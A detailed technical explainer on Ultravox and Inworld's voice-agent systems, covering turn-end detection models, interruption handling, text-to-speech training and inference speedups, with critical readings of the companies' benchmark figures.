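Even when the caller has clearly finished, the end-of-turn token may get a probability well below one half. It shares the total probability with every word the caller might say next, and almost any complete sentence can continue with "and" or "because". A threshold as low as 0.1 can therefore make sense. Developers can raise the threshold if the agent interrupts too often, or lower it if the agent fails to respond.

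Ultravox tested UltraVAD at this setting on 400 artificial examples in which the right answer depended on the earlier conversation. A language model labeled the examples, and Ultravox's staff checked the labels. UltraVAD was right in 77.5% of cases, compared with 63.0% for Smart-Turn V2, an audio-only model. UltraVAD recognized 97.5% of the finished turns, but only 69.6% of the turns it declared finished were actually finished.

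These percentages fit a test set of 200 finished and 200 unfinished turns. In that case, UltraVAD correctly identified 195 of the finished turns but also marked 85 of the unfinished ones as finished. Smart-Turn V2 correctly identified 158 finished turns and marked 106 unfinished ones as finished. UltraVAD was clearly better, but an agent using it would still have interrupted the caller in more than 40% of the unfinished turns. Ultravox chose the examples to be hard, so the interruption rate should be lower on ordinary calls.

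A different threshold would probably have struck a better balance. The area under the curve (AUC) is a measure that does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a model assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen finished turn than to a randomly chosen unfinished one, so guessing would score 50%. UltraVAD scored 89.6% and Smart-Turn V2 scored 70.0%.

On single turns without context, UltraVAD scored 93.7% and Smart-Turn V2 scored 94.3%, but the figures come from different audio, so the small gap between them means little. Ultravox explained in its original post, *UltraVAD* (2025), that it did not have Pipecat's test recordings and had run UltraVAD on Smart-Turn's training recordings instead. The later version of the post lists both figures under the name of the same test set.

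Ultravox wrote in the original post that UltraVAD took in audio directly but had "yet to learn how to use paralinguistic cues", meaning intonation, pitch and pauses. The company planned further training to fix this. Ultravox criticised transcript-based systems for losing a caller's intonation, but its own model did not yet use intonation when it was released. UltraVAD's advantage over Smart-Turn V2 seems to have come from its use of the conversation's context.

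Developers can also handle dictated numbers in narrower ways. According to AssemblyAI's *Turn detection and interruptions*, the company's agent detects when a tool call requires a phone number, email address or date, and waits for the whole value. *The Trade-off Was in the Labels* describes a speech recogniser that writes an end-of-turn marker into the transcript alongside the words. In one run with a dictated number, the recogniser waited through two pauses and wrote the marker 0.42 seconds after the last digit. This method resembles UltraVAD's but suits a cascaded pipeline, which needs the transcript anyway.

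### Preparing the reply before the decision

UltraVAD has 8 billion parameters, which makes it too large to run about every 30 milliseconds for as long as the caller is talking. Ultravox's hosted service instead constantly runs a small speech detector that needs little compute. When this detector has found no speech for a short while, the service starts UltraVAD and the main Ultravox model together, and the main model begins writing a reply that the caller may not hear.

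The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the service waits for 200 milliseconds of silence, UltraVAD needs 150 milliseconds to reach a decision, and the main model and the text-to-speech model together need 500 milliseconds to produce the first sound. If the service ran these steps in sequence, the caller would wait

200 + 150 + 500 = 850 milliseconds

from the last word to the start of the reply. When UltraVAD and the reply start together, only the slower of the two matters:

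200 + max(150, 500) = 700 milliseconds.

UltraVAD decides 350 milliseconds after the caller stops, while the service is still preparing the reply, so the decision doesn't lengthen the wait. It would do so only if UltraVAD took longer than 500 milliseconds, because the service would then have to hold back finished audio.

By Ultravox's own figures, there is plenty of time to run UltraVAD. Li put the time to first audio at around 500 milliseconds from the moment the models start, and the model card lists 65 to 110 milliseconds for one run of UltraVAD on an Nvidia A6000 processor. Li wrote that Ultravox chose a large, accurate model over a small, fast one because of this spare time.

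If the caller was only pausing, the service discards the unfinished reply, then has to run UltraVAD and generate a reply again at the next pause. A caller who reads out a phone number in three groups could trigger three replies, two of which the service would discard. The caller doesn't hear the discarded replies, and since Ultravox charges by the minute, it seems to bear the expense of the extra computing itself. Tool calls need more care because the software cannot always undo an action such as cancelling an order. A safe design would hold back any such call until UltraVAD had confirmed that the caller had finished. Li's posts do not explain how Ultravox handles this.

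Developers on Ultravox's service can adjust the minimum time the agent waits to respond after a caller seems to have finished speaking. Ultravox's *Understanding VAD* gives a default of 0.384 seconds, which is twelve of the detector's 32-millisecond frames. This does not necessarily add to the 700 milliseconds in the example, because the minimum can pass while the reply is still being prepared. A shorter minimum makes the agent more likely to interrupt, and a longer one makes it seem slow.

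Inworld had been working on the same idea. Its company history, as reproduced by Releasebot, lists an April 2024 US patent for preparing a reply while the person is still speaking.

### Inworld's SAVA

Inworld's Realtime API originally used other developers' turn-detection methods. In April, Gibbs (2026) wrote in *What Is Semantic VAD?* that the API combined the Silero speech detector with a Smart Turn model. Developers could set its "eagerness" to low, medium or high, or leave the choice to the service. This setting governs the same trade-off as UltraVAD's threshold. Gibbs recommended low for language tutors and coaching apps, whose users need time to think, and high for booking lines, where callers expect quick exchanges.

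On 18 November 2026, seven weeks after it announced the acquisition, Inworld released SAVA as an open-weight model and said the model already handled turn-taking in its voice products. SAVA replaces both parts of the earlier arrangement. It processes the audio continuously and, every 40 milliseconds, returns the probability that the current frame contains speech and the probability that the speaker's turn has ended. Developers set their own rules for what the agent does with these probabilities.

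SAVA has 25.5 million parameters, about one three-hundredth the size of UltraVAD's backbone. It processes each 40-millisecond frame in under 3 milliseconds on one thread of an Apple M3 Max processor, so a developer can run it without a graphics processor. Because SAVA runs continuously, the agent does not have to wait for a silence before checking whether the turn is over, and SAVA can detect the end of a turn within tens of milliseconds of the last word.

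In Inworld's demonstration, an agent asks a caller where the driver should pick them up. The caller answers, "I'm at the corner of Fifth and…" and pauses for most of a second. SAVA keeps the end-of-turn probability low because it uses the sentence so far in its prediction. In the same way, it could distinguish "My number is 408" from "My area code is 408." But in the demonstration it receives only the caller's side of the conversation. If the caller said just "408", SAVA, unlike UltraVAD, would not have the agent's question to help it judge whether the caller had finished.

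Inworld compared SAVA with smart-turn v3.2, a later version of the model Ultravox had used in its own comparison. The model page *Smart Turn v3.x* lists 8 million parameters and an encoder from the smallest version of Whisper. The main test used the AMI corpus, a collection of recorded meetings, in which Inworld identified 5,043 points where one speaker stopped and another took over.

| Test | Measure | SAVA | smart-turn v3.2 |
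|---|---|---|---|
| AMI meetings | Endings detected within 200 ms | 85.5% | 30.8% |
| AMI meetings | Endings detected within 400 ms | 91.2% | 41.8% |
| AMI meetings | Endings detected within 1,000 ms | 93.5% | 59.6% |
| Pipecat's smart-turn test set | AUC | 0.980 | 0.983 |
| LiveKit's eot-bench, read 0.2 s into a pause | Score | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| LiveKit's eot-bench, read at any point in a pause | Score | 0.82 | 0.86 |
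| Easy Turn | Score | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The AMI result is impressive, but it measures only how many real endings each model detected and how soon. Inworld's announcement gives no matching figure for how often either model wrongly detected an ending during a pause. A model that marked every moment as an ending would score 100%. The 200-millisecond limit also puts smart-turn at a disadvantage, because developers usually run it 200 milliseconds into a pause, as Inworld noted. SAVA's lead at one second, 93.5% to 59.6%, is therefore stronger evidence than the headline figure.

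Eot-bench comes closer to measuring both kinds of error. LiveKit's *Solving end of turn detection* describes it as a test on real speech in English and 13 other languages, in which the model must decide at every pause whether the caller has finished. It should wait through pauses within the turn and respond quickly at the end. The two models score almost the same on this test, and which one ranks higher depends on when the test reads their predictions.

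SAVA clearly lost on the Easy Turn test, where it scored 0.51. Inworld suspected that the recordings were the cause, since most are artificial speech joined together and labeled afterwards, while SAVA was trained on real conversations, but it had not confirmed this. Inworld did not name the metric in its announcement. If it is AUC, as in the Pipecat test, SAVA did barely better than guessing.

When used only to detect speech, SAVA scored higher than Silero on seven of nine sets of results, and five of those leads were too large to attribute to chance. It matched Silero on one collection of Mandarin meetings and scored lower on another. SAVA was also less likely to mistake everyday sounds for speech. In 93.2% of clips without speech, the probability it gave for speech never rose above 0.5, compared with 87.1% for Silero. SAVA has an advantage in these comparisons because it uses the 120 milliseconds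 of audio after each frame to judge that frame, while Silero uses no later audio.

No source credits the Ultravox team with SAVA. Inworld's announcement mentions neither Ultravox nor UltraVAD, and the company's history lists the acquisition and the release as separate milestones. SAVA and UltraVAD also have little in common technically. Former Ultravox staff may have helped in the last weeks, but nothing published shows that they did. Inworld did not say whether Ultravox's service, which has its own turn detection, now uses SAVA.

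### When the caller speaks over the agent

While the agent is talking, the software must instead decide whether a sound means the agent should stop. The agent should stop at once if the caller says "wait, that's the wrong order", but not if the caller says "mm-hm" to show attention, which linguists call a backchannel. An agent that stops for every backchannel will keep interrupting itself. The sound might also come from a television, another person in the room, or the agent's own voice returning through the microphone.

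Ultravox's service decides whether a caller is interrupting the agent partly by how long the caller speaks. By default, 0.09 seconds is enough, and almost any "mm-hm" lasts longer than that. A developer can raise the minimum, at the risk of missing a quick "no" or "stop". The company makes its detector sensitive on purpose. According to Ultravox's *Overview* of noise handling, users expect immediate responses, and other models, including noise cancellation, correct the false alarms.

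The published version of UltraVAD does not handle interruptions or backchannels such as "mm-hm", which Li described as separate problems and left for later versions. This matters for the acquisition because Stiffler described Ultravox as a builder of models that can handle interruptions. Ultravox's service does let callers interrupt, but the company has published no measurements of how well it distinguishes interruptions from backchannels.

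SAVA does not solve the problem either, because it responds to any voice. Inworld told developers to handle interruptions and brief acknowledgments with their own rules. It also warned that a television in the next room can trigger the model, and recommended first filtering the audio with Voice Isolator, a noise-removal model it released the same day. Inworld's Realtime API has an extension for backchannels and a setting that lets the caller's speech interrupt a reply. AssemblyAI's agent uses the meaning of the caller's words to decide whether to stop, so it stops for "wait, stop" but not for "uh-huh."

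Judging by meaning takes time because a backchannel, such as "mm-hm", and an interruption sound alike at first. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, OpenAI's silence-based detector reacted to interruptions after a median of 184 milliseconds and caught 99% of them, but it also reacted to 45.8% of the backchannels and noises. Voice Activity Projection (VAP), a research model that predicts who will be speaking over the next moments, reacted to only 10.7% of those sounds, but it caught 94.5% of interruptions and took 994 milliseconds to react.

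Eskimez and colleagues treat that delay of nearly a second as a weakness. But in the same recordings, people who were interrupted kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds before they stopped. An agent that takes a second to stop may therefore seem less rude than the comparison with faster software suggests, at least when the caller is not trying to prevent a mistake.

All the models that Jiang and colleagues tested for interruptions made more false alarms in casual conversation than in arguments, because friendly listeners produce more backchannels. VAP's false alarm rate was 13% in casual conversation and 9% in arguments. Conversations in companion apps, one of Inworld's main markets, are also casual, so Inworld has more reason than most suppliers to solve this problem.

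### What TurnBench measures

TurnBench is useful because it counts both missed endings and false alarms, and because neither Inworld nor Ultravox designed it. Sesame, which also develops voice models, built it with universities and two data companies. They recorded 106 voice actors in 154 conversations of six types, including casual talk, storytelling, instruction and argument. Three people labeled each conversation, and the benchmark keeps only events that at least two of them agreed on. This makes the scores more reliable but removes some of the most ambiguous moments.

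A system must specify the exact estimated time at which each speaker finished. It gets credit for an ending if it responds between 0.25 seconds before and 3 seconds after the point the labelers chose, and a penalty if it responds during a pause. The public ranking is based on the share of endings found, but a system that responds to more than 15% of the pauses ranks below all those within the limit. A delay of almost three seconds still counts as a success, so the ranking is meaningful only alongside the median delay.

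| System | Endings found | Pauses mistaken for endings | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime, silence only | 95.5% | 52.5% | 282 ms |
| OpenAI Realtime, with a turn-detection model | 30.3% | 1.8% | 793 ms |
| Smart Turn v3 | 75.2% | 4.7% | 1,017 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1,234 ms |
| Voice Activity Projection | 84.5% | 5.5% | 368 ms |
| Neosapience Nunchi v2 | 95.9% | 6.4% | 254 ms |
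| Kuroko | 98.3% | 6.5% | 619 ms |

The results for the two OpenAI entries differ greatly by method. The system detects nearly every ending when it relies on silence alone, but it also speaks during half the pauses. Adding a turn-detection model almost eliminates these interruptions but makes the system miss most endings. Gemini's delay is not strictly comparable with the others because it includes the time to generate a reply and send it over the network.

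Jiang and colleagues tested 14 systems and concluded in August 2026 that none was fast, selective and thorough at once. For turn endings, that conclusion was soon out of date. By late November, the public ranking on Sesame's *TurnBench* site had 13 outside entries above VAP, the best of the original systems. Nunchi v2 found 95.9% of endings and was faster than VAP, with only slightly more false alarms. People are still much faster, and excluding interruptions, they began their turns a median of 151 milliseconds before the other speaker had finished.

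The benchmark covers only clean studio recordings of two people speaking English, so a high score does not guarantee good results on a noisy phone line. Some of the newer entries may also score well partly because they were trained on 104 hours of conversations that the TurnBench team released with the same kind of labels as the benchmark.

Neither UltraVAD nor SAVA appeared in the late November ranking. Their developers' tests do not show which is better, because Ultravox and Inworld compared their models with different versions of Smart Turn on different recordings.

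## How Inworld's models speak the reply and how they are served

After the language model writes "Yes, it left this morning," a text-to-speech model turns the sentence into sound. Inworld has explained in detail how its first voice model, TTS-1, does this, but it has published much less about Realtime TTS-2, the newer model that now produces the built-in Inworld voices on Ultravox.

### From text to a waveform

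*TTS-1 Technical Report* (Poletaev, Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the older model, TTS-1, with 1.6 billion parameters, and TTS-1-Max, with 8.8 billion. Inworld built them on two of Meta's language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ultravox used Llama 3.1 8B as a backbone in 2024, so both companies had adapted the same model, Ultravox to take in speech and Inworld to produce it.

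A language model outputs tokens from a fixed list, so Inworld uses an audio codec to represent sound as tokens. The codec's encoder compresses each second of speech into 50 tokens, each drawn from 65,536 possibilities, and its decoder turns tokens back into sound. Inworld added the 65,536 audio tokens to Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 text tokens, which lets the model continue from a written sentence with audio tokens as it normally would with more words.

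Suppose "Yes, it left this morning" takes 1.5 seconds to say. TTS-1 produces it as follows:

1. The software assembles a prompt from a short recording of the chosen voice (as audio tokens), a transcript of that recording and the new sentence.
2. The language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until it has 75 audio tokens.
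3. The decoder converts the 75 tokens into 72,000 measurements of a sound wave, which a loudspeaker can play.

In the third step, two sets of layers in the decoder multiply the number of time steps by three and then by two. A standard signal-processing operation, the inverse short-time Fourier transform, then produces 160 measurements for each step:

50 × 3 × 2 × 160 = 48,000 measurements a second.

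X-codec2, the published codec design that Inworld started from, produced only 16,000 measurements a second. The higher rate preserves more high-pitched detail, but callers on an ordinary phone line will not hear most of it. Inworld's service sends 8,000 a second by default for the two audio formats common in telephone networks.

The second step is partly random, so the same sentence can sound different each time. Developers could reduce the randomness, which kept the voice closer to the original recording but made it less expressive.

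### How Inworld trained TTS-1

Inworld trained the codec on about 110,000 hours of speech. In early experiments, the decoder often got the volume of short segments wrong, so a listener could hear jumps when the software joined them. Inworld added a penalty for this, the average of

(X − X̂)², where X = 20 · log₁₀(r + 0.00001).

Here r is the root mean square of the original sound wave, a measure of its strength. X is the resulting volume in decibels, and X̂ is the volume of the decoder's version. A segment that is 3 decibels too quiet therefore adds nine times as much to the penalty as a segment that is 1 decibel too quiet.

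The language model then went through three stages of training. First, it learned to predict the next audio token in about a million hours of mostly untranscribed recordings. Inworld mixed in ordinary text so that the model would not lose its ability to process written language. In the second stage, the model learned to produce the speech that matches a given text, using about 200,000 hours of recordings with transcripts. Inworld had removed the recordings with the poorest sound and those with unusually fast or slow speech.

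The last stage used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model produced eight versions of each sentence, and each received the score

R = e^(−2.5 · WER) + (S + 1)/2 + (D − 1)/4.

WER is the word error rate, the share of words that Whisper gets wrong when it transcribes the generated audio. S measures how closely the voice matches the reference recording, from −1 to 1. D is a program's estimate of how a person would rate the sound quality, from 1 to 5. Suppose two versions of the five-word sentence both have S = 0.6 and D = 4.2, but Whisper misreads one word in the second. The first scores 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 and the second about 2.2. Training compares each score with the average of the eight, then makes the model more likely to produce the above-average versions and less likely to produce the below-average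 ones.

This stage lowered the average word error rate on English test sentences from 7.9% to 6.3% for TTS-1 and from 6.9% to 5.1% for TTS-1-Max. Some improvement was to be expected because the score rewards a low error rate, and it does not show that people preferred the result. In a blind listening test that Inworld ran with about 20 people, listeners preferred TTS-1-Max to a model from ElevenLabs, a leading competitor, in 26 of 44 comparisons. With so few comparisons, that result could be due to chance.

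The score does not measure whether the delivery suits the situation, so a cheerful reading of "I'm sorry, your parcel is lost" could earn full marks. Poletaev and colleagues noted that Inworld could add a reward for emotion, but their reported experiments used only the three measures above.

Developers could instead control delivery by placing 15 tags in the text. Seven stood for sounds, such as [laugh] and [sigh], and eight for styles, such as [happy] and [whispering]. Sounds were fairly easy to teach because each occurs at one point in a sentence. Styles were harder. Inworld first tried putting a style tag in front of each training example, but the tags had no effect. The researchers suspected the cause was the codec, whose tokens do not separate a person's voice from their speaking style.

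They solved the problem by joining two recordings of the same speaker, one neutral and one in the named style, and placing the tag between the two transcripts. Because the speaker stayed the same, the model could learn which changes in sound the tag referred to. The training used only 180 hours of English speech from 340 people. The tags also worked in other languages, though less well.

During a live call, the software sends audio in pieces while the model generates the rest. To avoid clicks, it cuts only at near-silent points, such as the gaps between words, and saves any tokens after the cut for the next piece. Modular, a company that helped Inworld run the models efficiently, reports that the first two seconds of audio were ready in 200 milliseconds, about 70% faster than with a standard vLLM setup.

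Inworld published its training code but kept the trained models private to limit the risk of misuse, because TTS-1 can copy a voice from a short recording.

### What Inworld has disclosed about TTS-2

Inworld does not appear to have published a technical report on Realtime TTS-2. The launch post, Inworld's *Realtime TTS-2* (2026), explains what the model does but does not give its size, codec or training data.

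Descriptions also differ on how new the model is. Inworld wrote in its launch post that it had built TTS-2 "from the ground up" for live conversation. Two companies that resell access to it, Cloudflare (in *Inworld TTS 2*) and Replicate (in *Realtime TTS 2*), wrote that it builds on TTS-1.5, which Inworld released in January 2026. Microsoft's *Inworld TTS 1.5 Max* describes that version as autoregressive, which means that, like TTS-1, it generates speech in steps that each depend on the ones before. TTS-2 probably works the same way. This design would also suit TTS-2's new ability to use earlier conversation, because a model that already takes a voice recording as audio tokens could take previous turns in the same form. Inworld has not confirmed any of this.

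| Model | Released | Languages | How developers direct the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTS-1 and TTS-1-Max | June 2025 | 11 | 15 fixed tags |
| TTS-1.5 Mini and Max | January 2026 | 15 | A fixed set of emotions |
| Realtime TTS-2 | May 2026 (preview), August 2026 (general release) | 15, plus more than 90 experimental at launch | Instructions in ordinary English |
| Realtime TTS-2 Flash | August 2026 | Same as TTS-2 | Tags for sounds such as [laugh] only |

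Flash is for developers who care most about speed. By Inworld's measurements, it starts producing audio within 20 milliseconds in 90% of requests, compared with 100 milliseconds for TTS-2, excluding network delay. But developers can't direct how a line sounds with Flash, as they can with TTS-2.

### Directing the voice

With TTS-2, a developer writes directions in square brackets before the words they apply to. Inworld recommends full descriptions, such as "[speak sadly, as if something bad just happened]", and says they work much better than "[sad]". The directions must be in English even when the agent speaks another language.

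At first, a direction affected only the text just after it, and in a longer passage the voice could return to normal by itself. Since 6 August, according to Inworld's *TTS release notes* (2026), a direction has applied until the text contains a different one or the tag [reset]. This is more predictable, but it can surprise developers who relied on the old behaviour. For example, if an agent's text contains "[shout] Hi" followed by an ordinary sentence, TTS-2 now shouts both.

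Nobody can write these directions by hand during a live call, so Inworld's *Prompting for TTS-2* recommends telling the language model to include them in its replies. For the customer who needed a parcel by Wednesday, the model might write "[apologetic, a little slower] I'm sorry, it won't arrive until Thursday." The voice can then sound sympathetic, but only if the language model has detected that the customer is unhappy. Ultravox's published training method does little to help its model detect this from tone, so on Ultravox the choice of direction would depend mainly on the customer's words.

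In a session on Inworld's Realtime API, TTS-2 can also use both the sound and the words of earlier turns. In Inworld's demonstration, the line "Okay, so what do you want to do next?" sounds brighter after a joke and softer and lower after bad news. This could make a cascaded pipeline sound less flat, because the caller's tone reaches the voice model even if the language model never receives it. However, the voice model can change only the delivery, so a gentle voice will not make the words appropriate if the language model has written a breezy answer to a distressed caller.

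The third main addition is a single voice that can speak many languages and switch between them mid-sentence. At launch, Inworld considered 15 languages ready for commercial use and called the rest experimental. The launch post says developers need not specify a language, but the release notes recommend doing so "for best results". When a developer specifies a language, the service uses a version of the voice prepared for it, if one exists, according to Inworld's *Synthesize speech (WebSocket)*.

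### Reasoning about how to say a line

On 28 October 2026, Inworld added an optional step it calls reasoning so that developers would have to write fewer directions, according to a post that Releasebot reproduces. Inworld gives the example "I can't believe you did that." The speaker might be delighted, hurt or astonished, but without further information TTS-2 gives the same neutral reading each time.

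With reasoning turned on, the developer sends the line and a separate description of the situation, which the voice never reads aloud. A language model uses both to write a direction, and TTS-2 follows it. When the description said a friend had arranged an unexpected reunion, the direction was "warm, delighted, speaking through a smile". When a partner had just admitted a betrayal, it was "quiet, hurt, with restrained disbelief". The service returns the direction with the audio, so a developer who dislikes a reading can check whether the problem lies in the direction or the voice. Any directions the developer writes take priority.

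Inworld called TTS-2 the first speech model with reasoning, which is generous because a separate language model does the reasoning before the speech model starts. Developers could already get a similar result by asking the agent's main language model to write directions for how to speak. Using the separate model is more convenient because Inworld maintains the instructions for writing those directions, but they can only be as good as the description of the situation.

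At launch, reasoning did not work in live two-way sessions, including those on the Realtime API. Inworld offered it for audio that an app can prepare one message at a time, such as audiobooks, lessons and voice messages, and said support for live sessions would follow. Its posts up to 2 December do not announce that support. Delay is a likely obstacle, because the direction has to be ready before the first word is spoken, but Inworld did not say how much time this step adds. For now, reasoning does little for the phone agents that Ultravox's customers build.

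A second part of the October update does apply to live calls. Inworld said the revised TTS-2 generates short replies about 13% faster and mid-length ones about 9% faster. It also fixed a fault that made the model skip words in long passages and drop final consonants such as "t" and "k", and made voices less prone to change gradually over a long session.

### What the change of model meant for Ultravox

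On 30 September, Inworld moved its built-in voices on Ultravox to TTS-2 and warned that pacing and intonation might differ. This probably matters little for most agents. It could matter more to a developer who has tuned an agent to read card numbers at a certain speed, or whose prompt tells the language model to write emotion tags, since a tag now stays in effect until another replaces it.

Further changes can arrive the same way. Inworld released the October update under the existing model name and said current users would get it automatically. An Ultravox agent with a built-in Inworld voice may therefore have changed twice in about a month without any action by its developer.

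The announcement does not establish whether these agents get all of TTS-2's features. Inworld described the use of the caller's voice as a feature of its Realtime API, which handles the whole conversation. Developers can also use text-to-speech alone over a continuous connection. According to Inworld's documentation, each new line sent this way takes account of the agent's previous lines, which keeps the delivery consistent, but developers can send only text and settings, not the caller's audio. If Ultravox uses this public connection, TTS-2 cannot respond to how the caller sounded. Inworld now owns both systems and could pass the audio across, though it has not said that it has done so. This would be one of the simplest ways to bring speech understanding and voice generation "closer together", as it promised.

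### How Inworld Inference shortens the wait

The text-to-speech model can't produce speech until the language model has generated some text, so Inworld also works on making language models respond sooner. It opened its hosting service for them, Inworld Inference, to all developers on 14 October 2026, after a private preview that began in March. The service runs open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 4 and members of the GLM family, which also includes Ultravox's backbone.

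A language model has to process the whole prompt before it can write the first token of a reply. In a conversation, the prompt contains everything said so far, so it grows with each turn. In the apps that Inworld served in the four weeks to 23 September, the typical prompt was 13 to 36 times as long as the reply. Most of the prompt is the same as on the previous turn, so much of the work is repeated.

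Inworld avoids the repetition by storing the intermediate results, called keys and values, that the model computes for each token. If a call has reached 3,500 tokens, all with stored results, and the caller's new question adds 20, the model has to process only those 20. It can reuse stored results only from the start of the prompt up to the first token that differs, because each token's results depend on all the tokens before it.

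The stored results sit in the memory of one server, and a large service has many servers. Inworld's router tracks which server holds which parts of each conversation. It chooses a server for each new turn by weighing how much of the conversation is already there against how busy the server is. When Inworld replayed 5,000 real requests to the model GLM 5.3 Flash, this routing raised the reuse rate for stored results from 25% to 47%. Inworld advertises reuse of "up to 90%" of each prompt, but typical traffic can fall well short of that.

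The other main method generates the reply faster. Normally a large model produces one token at a time, and for each one the processor has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Inworld therefore uses a small draft model to predict the next several tokens. The large model checks all the predictions in one pass and accepts them up to the first one it rejects, which it replaces with its own token. If it accepts them all, it adds one more. With the right acceptance rule, the replies have the same statistical distribution as those the large model would produce alone.

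The gain depends on how often the guesses are right. If the draft contains seven tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, given that the model has accepted those before it, the average number of tokens per pass is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁷ ≈ 4.2.

The 80% is illustrative, but Inworld did choose a draft length of seven for Gemma 4 26B. Checking the guesses had become the bottleneck on this model. The standard software used its fastest method only when the model was processing one new token, and a slower one when it had several guesses to check. Inworld rewrote that part and made other changes to the checking step. On replayed traffic, the median time to the first token fell from 154 to 117 milliseconds, and the time between tokens fell from 6.4 to 5.2 milliseconds. The model's scores in mathematics and reasoning stayed the same.

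The improvement in live use was smaller. Inworld reported that the median for live requests had fallen from 178 to 161 milliseconds since September, even though each server was handling about 1.8 times as many requests. The live figures are a better guide to what a caller would experience.

The time to the first token is also only part of the wait. As LiveKit points out in a post about its own Gemma 4 hosting, a voice agent needs enough text to start speaking. Inworld's text-to-speech service has a mode that accepts tokens as the language model writes them but normally holds them until the end of a sentence. For a first sentence of n tokens, the approximate wait is

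time to first token + (n − 1) × time between tokens.

Based on Inworld's replay figures, a seven-token sentence such as "Yes, it left this morning" would be ready after 117 + 6 × 5.2 ≈ 148 milliseconds, and a 30-token sentence after about 268. A developer can therefore save more time by asking for a short opening sentence than Inworld saved by rewriting the checking step.

Other companies use the same basic methods. Google Cloud offers routing based on stored results, and LiveKit uses draft models for Gemma 4, which produces its first token after about 100 milliseconds when the server is ready. According to SGLang, the open-source serving program that LiveKit uses, every version of Gemma 4 comes with a matching draft model. Inworld's advantage, if it has one, is how carefully it tunes these methods for each model. Inworld wrote in May that it did not claim to be the fastest provider on every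 measure.

### Whether Ultravox could use it

Ultravox has good reason to want faster hosting because its backbone, GLM 4.6, has 355 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as Gemma 4 26B. DeepInfra, another hosting company, notes that Gemma uses only 3.8 billion of its parameters for each token, which helps explain its speed. The 37 milliseconds that Inworld saved on Gemma would be a small part of the 500 or so that Ultravox allows for a first token. But each pass through a much larger model takes more work, so avoiding passes could save more time, though the Gemma figures are not enough to predict how much. GLM 4.6 also sends different tokens to different experts, so the processor may have to read more of the model's weights to check several guesses at once than to write one token.

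Storing earlier results should also help, because a voice agent's instructions and tool descriptions stay the same throughout a call. But Ultravox's model takes only the caller's latest turn as audio. On the next turn, those words change from audio vectors to text tokens, so the server can reuse stored results only up to that point and would have to process those words and the agent's last reply again. This adds relatively little work in a long call, since everything before them would still match.

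The router would also need to tell audio recordings apart. It identifies each part of a prompt by its contents, but Ultravox's software puts placeholders where the caller's words belong. If the router compared only the placeholders, it could confuse two different recordings of the same length. Inworld therefore cannot treat Ultravox's model as just another text model, but engineers can solve the problem by including the audio in the comparison.

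Developers on Inworld Inference can list backup models, and the router switches to the next one if the first takes too long to respond. This feature would be harder to use with Ultravox, because Ultravox's projector works with only one backbone. A backup would need either its own projector or a written transcript.

However, Ultravox keeps its GLM 4.6 backbone frozen, so the weights are the same as the public version's. Inworld could in principle use the same servers for Ultravox's calls and ordinary text requests, and run the audio encoder and projector separately.

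There is no published evidence that Ultravox runs on Inworld Inference. Inworld did not mention Ultravox in its post about the hosting service, published two weeks after it announced the acquisition, and neither company has reported moving Ultravox's calls to the service. Faster hosting is a plausible benefit of the acquisition, but Inworld had not announced it by early December.

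## How fast and accurate the two companies' systems are

Ultravox did best in a January 2026 test of long conversations, where its v0.7 model beat the voice models OpenAI and Google offered at the time. Inworld did best in tests of its voices alone. Both companies did worse in tests closer to a live call, and their main rivals have since released much stronger models.

### Thirty-turn conversations

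Daily, the company behind Pipecat, designed the January test around what businesses need from a voice agent. Daily's *Benchmarking LLMs for Voice Agent Use Cases* describes the test. The agent helps people at a conference and starts with instructions, background information and about half a dozen tools. The software then plays 30 recorded user turns in a fixed order and repeats the whole conversation ten times, for a total of 300 turns per system.

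Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, compares each response with a reference answer. It judges whether the agent made the right tool call, followed its instructions and avoided contradicting the background information (which Daily calls "knowledge grounding"). For example, the agent fails if a user who has already given her name asks to vote for a talk and the agent asks for her name again. For speech systems, the software also checks whether the agent responded properly when a response was due.

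| Measure | Ultravox v0.7 | GPT Realtime | Gemini Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 97.7% | 86.7% | 86.0% |
| Tool use (of 300 turns) | 293 | 271 | 258 |
| Instruction following | 294 | 260 | 261 |
| Knowledge grounding | 298 | 300 | 293 |
| Proper response | 300 | 296 | 278 |
| Median wait, no tool call | 0.864 s | 1.536 s | 2.624 s |
| Longest wait, no tool call | 1.888 s | 4.672 s | 30 s |
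| Mean wait, with tool call | 2.406 s | 2.199 s | 4.082 s |

Ultravox published all but the last row in January. In those rows, it trailed GPT Realtime only on knowledge grounding, and the difference was too small to mean much. Ultravox made two factual errors in 300 turns, and GPT Realtime made none.

Each system's overall score equals its lowest category count divided by 300. Ultravox's 97.7% is 293/300, GPT Realtime's 86.7% is 260/300 and Gemini Live's 86.0% is 258/300. According to the test's code repository, *Multi-Turn Eval* by kwindla (Daily's Kwindla Kramer), a turn passes only if the agent gets every judged category right. A system therefore can't pass more turns overall than it passes in its weakest category.

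A system reaches that maximum only if all its other failures fall on turns that it also failed in its weakest category. For Ultravox, the six instruction failures and two factual errors must all have occurred on the seven turns with tool-use failures. Some overlap is natural because certain mistakes count twice under the judging rules. For example, an agent that asks for needless confirmation instead of calling a tool fails on both tool use and instructions. But the overlap isn't always complete. GPT-4o, tested as a text model, passed 284 turns overall, although its lowest category count was 285. kwindla states the strict rule only for text models, so the calculation for speech systems may have differed slightly.

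Ultravox would rank above GPT Realtime and Gemini Live even if each of its failures occurred on a different turn. It had 7 + 6 + 2 = 15 failures, so it must have passed at least 285 of 300 turns, or 95.0%. GPT Realtime and Gemini Live could have scored at most 86.7% and 86.0%, respectively.

The scoring rule matters more when Daily compares speech models with text models. To show how far speech models lagged, Daily compared GPT Realtime's 86.7% with 94.9% for GPT-4.1, a text model. An earlier version of kwindla's results shows that the 94.9% is the average of GPT-4.1's three category scores. Under the strict rule, GPT-4.1 could have scored at most 91.0% on those results, because it followed instructions on only 273 turns. Daily's comparison therefore makes the gap look about twice as large as it was.

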